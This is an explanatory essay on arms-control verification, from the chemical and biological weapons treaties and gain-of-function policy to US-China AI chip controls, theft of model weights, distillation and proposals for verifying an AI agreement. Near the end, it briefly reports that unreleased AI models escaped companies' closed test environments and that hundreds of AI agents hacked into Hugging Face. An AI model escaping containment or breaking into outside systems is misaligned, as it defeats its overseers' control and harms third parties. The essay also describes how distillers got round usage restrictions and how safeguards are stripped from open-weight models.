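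The Chemical Weapons Convention was signed in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Each member must declare its chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. It must also declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. The treaty sorts those chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, with the tightest limits on chemicals that have few peaceful uses.

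Inspectors routinely visit a sample of the civilian plants to check that each matches its declaration. A member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, declared or not. The host cannot refuse, but it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site.

*Managed access* lets the host of a challenge inspection protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may cover equipment, put away documents, switch off computers, or limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make a reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way. Britain developed the method through practice inspections at its own military sites, including a nuclear weapons store. The aim is to reveal whether the host is complying and little else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an inspection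 that did this would make a deal possible.

Managed access works only if the host wants to prove its innocence. Russia placed similar limits on the visits of 1993 and 1994, and each time it refused access, the visitors became more suspicious. The method has never been tested in a real challenge inspection because no member has requested one. Governments may fear that a failed accusation would embarrass them or prompt an accusation in return.

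The American chemical industry supported the treaty and helped design its inspection rules, but Congress weakened those rules. A 1998 law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. The United States was also late to declare its civilian plants. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, European governments complained that, as a result, their countries had received nearly 60% of industry inspections in 1998.

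The treaty's clearest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. OPCW (2023) reports that its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tons of chemical weapons by 7 July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared munition. That was 11 years after the treaty's extended deadline. Destroying the weapons safely was slow and expensive, and communities near the plants worried about accidents.

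### Syria, Russia and undeclared weapons

Inspectors could confirm that members had destroyed what they declared, but had trouble finding what members left out. In August 2013 a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by an American estimate. Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy.

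Syria had not declared everything. International investigators later blamed its forces for further attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, and with chlorine, which no country could ban outright because it has industrial uses such as water treatment. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN-OPCW team assigning blame. The convention's members responded the next year by giving the OPCW the power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These measures established what had happened but did not punish the people who ordered the attacks.

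After the Assad government fell in December 2024, Syria's new leaders invited inspectors back. The OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the old program, far more than Assad had declared.

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The following year, a nerve agent that it had developed but never declared poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Members added agents of this kind to the treaty's lists in 2019, but another poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020.

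The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspections, achieved more than the uninspected Biological Weapons Convention, despite the horrifying chemical attacks in Syria. Assad gave up most of a large arsenal, and investigators could examine his later violations while he was still in power. The Soviet Union gave up nothing under the Biological Weapons Convention for about 15 years. The comparison is not entirely fair to the biological treaty, because Syria faced a military threat and the Soviet Union was a superpower.

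### Why the United States rejected biological inspections

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations, visits to laboratories, and investigations of suspected violations. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen 2001) reports that by July 2001 about 50 countries had accepted the chairman's draft as a basis for finishing the work. On 25 July the United States rejected the draft and said no changes could make it acceptable.

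Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, argued that the protocol would not catch or deter a government determined to cheat, because it could do illegal work at a site it had not declared. He also argued that inspections would expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets, and objected that some countries were using the talks to attack Western export controls on biological equipment.

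Australia replied that the draft already protected confidential information, and that inspections could make cheating harder even if they weren't foolproof. Both sides had a point. The visits of the 1990s had shown that a hostile host could frustrate inspectors even when they knew what to look for, but they had also confirmed much of what Pasechnik said. Declarations would at least have given analysts something to compare with intelligence.

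American biodefense was a more awkward problem than Mahley's speech suggested. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects that tested the limits of the treaty, including work on a model of a Soviet biological bomb. The government said the projects were defensive and legal. Foreign inspectors who found them might have disagreed, and explaining the projects could have revealed weaknesses in American defenses.

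Other countries would not go ahead without the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry. Some had their own doubts about the draft and were content to let Washington take the blame. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* urged negotiators to continue, since their mandate had no time limit, but the talks never resumed.

Dando and Whitby (2025) still expect an effective biological treaty to need declarations, visits and inspections like those in the chemical treaty. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would obtain information from governments that keep their laboratories closed.

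### The bird-flu papers

Secrecy became an issue in civilian biology in 2011, when two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier led one group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin, both with American government funding. They wanted to find out whether the virus could cause a pandemic, and they argued that publishing the genetic changes would help health officials watch for them in nature.

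Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the details of the mutations. The board feared that someone could use those details to make a dangerous virus. It had no power to censor the papers, but the journals agreed to wait while the government looked for a way to give the full results to researchers who needed them.

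In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to about a year. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, most of the experts favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reconsidered revised versions in March and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

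The board changed its mind partly because the researchers had clarified their results. Fouchier explained that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The board also heard more about how the work could help track the disease. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the government had arranged the March meeting to produce the answer it wanted.

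Partial publication had also turned out to be impractical. Somebody would have had to decide which of thousands of researchers and health officials around the world could see the details, then trust all of them to keep the details secret. Countries that had supplied virus samples expected to share in the results. Since 1985, American policy had been to either classify sensitive research or leave it open, so officials had no established category in between. Restricting the papers could have brought them under export controls, from which openly published research was exempt.

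The proposal came too late in any case, because Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had seen drafts. The flu researchers could have discussed the risk before doing the experiments, when they could still decide whether to create the knowledge.

The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export license before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the license in April 2012. Dutch courts later disagreed over the case and did not settle whether a scientific paper needs such a license.

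### Restricting the experiments

American policy then shifted from restricting papers to reviewing experiments before they began. In March 2012 the government ordered its agencies to review research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, it paused funding for some work that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects.

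A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The order cut off federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and for some research in countries the government distrusted or whose oversight it thought inadequate.

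The replacement was more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, gives its approval date as 20 July 2026. The new policy bars federal funding for domestic research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways, and for certain foreign research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous biological projects.

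Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones are based on the possible consequences of an experiment. A list is easy to follow, but it misses dangerous work on anything not listed. Judging consequences covers such work, but it requires scientists and officials to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Cautious institutions may drop useful vaccine research, while optimistic ones may underestimate a risk.

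Funding rules also apply only to people who seek federal money. The 2025 order called for a strategy to limit and track risky research that receives no federal funds, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump executive order restricts funding for dangerous gain of function research*. Neither approach binds a foreign government, which could continue the same work or suspect the United States of doing it in secret.

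### A call not to build mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create *mirror bacteria*, which did not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same set of forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. The scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such an organism, and that the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

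The scientists thought that building a mirror cell was probably at least a decade away and would take a large effort. They recommended that nobody try to build one and that funders refuse to support such work, unless new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. Some of them had been working toward mirror cells themselves. The group did not oppose making individual mirror molecules, which may lead to drugs that last longer in the body.

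Like Szilard in 1939, the 38 scientists were trying to stop a danger before anyone had created it, but they published their warning with a long technical report. Publication could give a reckless government the idea. It also let other scientists check the reasoning, and a secret agreement among 38 people would not have restrained laboratories that had never heard of it.

Restraint requires less sacrifice with mirror bacteria than it did in flu research or nuclear physics. No company sells them, no patient depends on them, and an army would have trouble protecting its own country from them. Researchers still disagree about how close permitted work should come to making a mirror cell, because some of the tools that could make drugs could also help build one.

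## Artificial intelligence: chips, stolen secrets and the US-China contest

Unlike mirror bacteria, artificial intelligence already has customers in nearly every industry, and in armies and intelligence services. American companies build the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Since 2022 the United States has tried to preserve that lead by denying China the best chips. It has had more trouble protecting the models that American companies build with those chips.

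### What a rival might want

CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* defines *frontier AI* as cutting-edge, general-purpose systems. A rival trying to catch up with a company that builds these systems could target its chips, model weights, or methods and outputs.

Chips are physical goods, so governments can count them and stop them at a border. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and very few companies can supply them. Nvidia in California designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest circuits.

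Model weights are the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them gets a finished model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Methods are the know-how behind training, and employees take much of it with them when they change jobs. Outputs are a model's answers, which a company has to give to its customers. A competitor posing as a customer can use those answers to train its own model.

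### Chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, which dominate parts of the equipment market, announced their own restrictions in 2023. The US rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the department stopped exempting chips with slow data exchange, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip for China, the H20.

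In its last days, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which would have capped the number of chips that most countries could buy and required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that officials promised a replacement without saying what it would look like.

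US policy on chip sales to China then changed several times. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. The Chinese government discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful, in return for 25% of the revenue.

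Seven months later, few H200s had reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his statement also covered Hong Kong. Kessler has since pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

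Chinese companies could also legally get around the controls by renting time on Nvidia's best chips in other countries' data centers, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips abroad, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Chip exporters and data centers must investigate who owns their customers. The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see an unusually high risk that buyers will pass chips on. It took effect three days after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as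 Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Washington had loosened its limits on the chips China could buy.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Estimates of smuggling are rough. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors alleged that its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with a made-up brand's.

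The largest case under scrutiny concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang of Megaspeed helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, but the company reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR. PBS News reports that he told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. He said Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

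China's own production is growing from a low base. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei's output would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 because Nvidia was improving faster. Huawei's output would have been lower still if it had not used an intermediary to get TSMC to manufacture for it. It obtained more than two million chip dies that way, by one American estimate.

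The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap between their chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In some fields the gap is now smaller. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with the House committee on China, describes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

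### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power limits how many models a country can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many users it can serve. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told Congress in July 2026 that democracies' hold on chip production gave America "a large structural advantage", and criticized the Trump administration for easing the limits. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, supported the argument about computing power in 2024 when he said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

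Critics reply that an embargo protects the rival's own industry from competition. Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He had an obvious interest in selling there, but it is plausible that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers, because Chinese developers had preferred Nvidia's chips and the software written for them, and would have had little reason to switch without them.

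Beijing had been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2015, before the controls began, and the controls helped that effort by giving private Chinese companies the same goal. The poor sales of the H20 and H200 suggest that this effect is hard to reverse. A government that has just faced one embargo expects another and may turn down chips that Washington offers.

US export controls on chips have probably delayed China by keeping it from building as many large data centers as it wanted. They have done less to hold back its best models, partly because a company that is catching up already knows what works and can skip the leader's failed experiments. It can also learn directly from the leader's models, and the chip shortage gives it more reason to do so.

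### Insiders and spies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets without hacking. In 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account. He pasted their contents into a notes program on his work laptop and saved them as new documents, which hid their origin from Google's monitoring. The files described the chips, networks and software of the company's AI supercomputers. He was also working for two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. A grand jury indicted him in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. That April, a former CIA officer told senators that Ding had used the stolen technology to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns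 China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. The trial did not establish how much the stolen files helped anyone in China.

In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American counterintelligence had fallen behind. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, who said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. The White House had told security agencies to help protect AI, but had not given them a dedicated counterintelligence plan like the one it had ordered for quantum computing.

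A wider hunt for spies could also drive away scientists of Chinese descent, many of whom work in American AI laboratories, and that would give China their methods without any espionage. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at another House hearing that June cautioned against broad anti-China measures. The Justice Department had dropped its "China Initiative" in 2022 after critics complained that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

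Protecting weights is a more technical problem. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal them, including bribing staff, exploiting software flaws and tampering with hardware before delivery. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should stop:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate budget |
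|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | $10 million |
| SL5 | Those powers' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND's researchers judged that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that any company would need help from national security agencies to do so. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. A company can also limit how fast data leaves its network. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take nearly 12 days, which gives defenders time to notice. But the company has to run the same weights in many data centers to serve its customers, and its researchers need access to improve them, so the strictest security would slow the company's work, as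 in the Manhattan Project.

### Distillation

A rival can learn from a model without access to its weights. In *distillation*, developers put questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep the good answers and train a weaker "student" to produce similar ones. In the original version, the student also learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible answer. An outside customer usually sees only the text, so the copy is cruder. Competitors therefore try to get the teacher to write out its reasoning, which shows the student how to reach an answer.

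In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review shows that this technique, known as distillation, has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use in China with government encouragement, though the government documents do not tell companies to distill American models in particular.

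Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, but American companies object to how Chinese competitors obtain the outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competing ones. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

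Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in a joint advisory in September. They accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu), of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since late 2024. The advisory describes a gray market of "transfer stations", which relay requests to hide their origin from the American company, and software that switches routes when one is blocked. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that the agencies worded Beijing's role carefully. They wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of accusing the government of directing them.

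The agencies also suggested that American companies secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The idea resembles Gus Weiss's plan to feed the KGB faulty technology. But Weiss could be fairly sure who was getting the technology, while an AI company could mistake an honest customer for a distiller and give them bad answers, and the customer would have no way of knowing.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but had promised nothing specific.

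The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The same American official said Washington considers it the main reason, and the advisory calls it the core of the companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. A company therefore still has to collect most of its data elsewhere and pay for a very large training run before it has a model that distillation can improve much. Distillation then supplies the most useful training data cheaply, and could account for a large part of the model's final skill. But the claim that distillation is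 the main reason for China's progress goes beyond the public evidence, and the officials and companies making it want tighter controls on China. It is easier to accept the advisory's narrower point that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the data it had distilled.

According to Axios, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that companies relying on distillation will struggle as American companies get better at detecting it. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that depending on distillation could stifle original work. If so, China would stay close behind the United States but not overtake it.

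American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that such models were spreading through American business because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good. The committee's investigators also concluded that American companies were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

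Theft and distillation become more attractive when a country cannot buy what it needs. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration, told Congress that China's weakness in capital, talent and chips pushes it toward illegitimate methods (Mahmood (2026)). He was criticizing China, but his argument also implies that successful chip controls give China more reason to target everything else that American companies need to protect.

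### How each government controls its own companies

The US government has also begun to decide who may use American models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers of the most advanced models to voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, the publicly released version of Mythos. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July.

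Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had requested the limit. It had shared the partners' names with the government. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both conclude that the United States now licenses AI models in all but name. The latter accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, and that secret rules would let a president favor friendly companies. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, or whether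 it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on model releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones win foreign customers. The first delays lasted only weeks, so the greater risk for foreign customers is that Washington can cut off a service overnight. Holding back a model does have one advantage, which is that Chinese rivals cannot distill it without being able to query it.

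On 16 October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but would not cover foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American action in June had restricted that kind of remote use. The Chinese draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

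The exemption protects a policy that suits Beijing. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House committee believes that China wants other countries to depend on its models. But *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, though export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points. By the House committee's account, anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. China is exposed to this too, because a criminal anywhere can use a Chinese model to attack Chinese banks.

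### What an agreement could check

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start from chips, because large training runs need so many. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 33 trillion tokens, takes about 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice, so finishing the run in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips.

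In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors could check a limit on such runs:

1. Governments keep track of advanced chips from the factory onward, so that no country can build up a large hidden stock.
2. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
3. The owner keeps a log of every large training run.
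4. Inspectors pick chips at random and test whether their fingerprints match the logs.

Inspectors could detect a forbidden run by checking a small random sample of chips. If a country declared a million chips and used 32,000 of them for such a run, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one that had taken part, according to the sampling formula nuclear inspectors use. The fingerprints would not reveal the weights, which should ease the trade-off between transparency and security.

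The scheme depends on every chip being listed. If the middle estimate of smuggling in 2024 is right, enough chips reached China illegally that year for about four such runs at once. Governments would also have to account for millions of chips that were sold before any agreement and do not record fingerprints.

Better algorithms would weaken the check every year. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that trend, the run that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in two years, and the same inspection would catch it only a third of the time. Inspectors could restore the original odds of catching it by examining about 800 chips, but eventually a dangerous run would need too few chips to stand out. Developers also improve models after the main run, and get more from them by running many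 copies for longer, so a limit on training alone would miss part of the danger.

Distrust of the hardware is another obstacle. When American lawmakers proposed in 2025 to require exported chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or shutdown features. Nvidia said it did not. A chip that reports to inspectors would raise the same suspicion, unless both countries could examine its design.

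Satellites would be less intrusive, as they were for missiles. The 32,000 chips and their cooling would draw about 45 megawatts, and a building with that much power and cooling equipment is hard to hide, so satellites could help find an undeclared data center. But a photograph cannot show whether its computers are training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather, so someone would still have to go inside to check.

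The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes another basis for a deal, using trade limits to slow AI development. It appeared days after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slowing frontier development. Unreleased models had broken out of companies' closed test environments, and 700 OpenAI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such accidents could hurt both countries, so they have a reason to cooperate even without trust. This shared risk also makes shared safety methods, like the warhead locks of the 1960s, an easier first subject for negotiation than limits on capability.

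Official talks have not got as far as discussing inspectors. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement required no concessions from either side and has no means of verification. The Chengdu talks of July 2026 dealt partly with the dispute over distillation, in which each side defended its own companies.

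In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over American objections. According to Al Jazeera, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries on 23 November 2026 to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The United States has the most advanced models, and a framework it opposed would not bind it.

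### How far the nuclear analogy goes

People who want international control of AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, and the comparison works best for chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips come from a few expensive plants, and training a frontier model takes a large supply of them. The 1946 plan for atomic energy was meant to control the whole field by controlling uranium mines, and the supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than the supply of uranium was.

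The US government owned the bomb program, and Congress could make its results secret from the moment of discovery. Frontier AI belongs to private companies, which build it largely with private money and hire staff from around the world, including from China. The events of June 2026 show that Washington can still stop a release, but it depends on the companies to find out what a model can do and to catch spies. The companies also compete with one another, so a treaty between two governments would have to restrain several competitors on each side.

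AI models are harder to control than nuclear weapons because they can be copied. When A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge designs, Pakistan still had to buy the parts and build a plant. Someone who steals the weights of a trillion-weight model could run it on one or two servers of eight chips each. Chips still limit what the thief can do, because running thousands of copies takes thousands of servers. Verification is also harder. A state can prove that it has dismantled a warhead by letting inspectors watch, but no inspector could confirm that a state had deleted its last copy of a model. A ban on a model that already exists would therefore be close to impossible to verify.

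Civilian AI gives cheats better cover than civilian nuclear power does. A country that wants to use a nuclear power program to build a bomb has to enrich or reprocess material, which gives inspectors weeks or months to notice. But an AI model that helps a programmer fix a security flaw can help an attacker exploit the same flaw a minute later. Companies also use AI throughout their business, so an inspector who could see everything a model was doing would learn a great deal about the whole economy. For these reasons, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their "dead zone". Chips might fall outside it if inspectors could check them without seeing what they were computing, as Shavit proposes.

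Governments have also not agreed on a threshold above which an AI model counts as dangerous. The IAEA can use a fixed "significant quantity" of 8 kg for plutonium because the physics does not change. For AI, American officials required reporting above 10²⁶ operations in 2023 and dropped the requirement in 2025, while European law uses 10²⁵. The Trump administration's framework reportedly defines frontier models by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so the threshold moves with every release. Mythos Preview was on the dangerous side of it in April 2026, but by September anyone could download a model with similar skill at cyberattacks.
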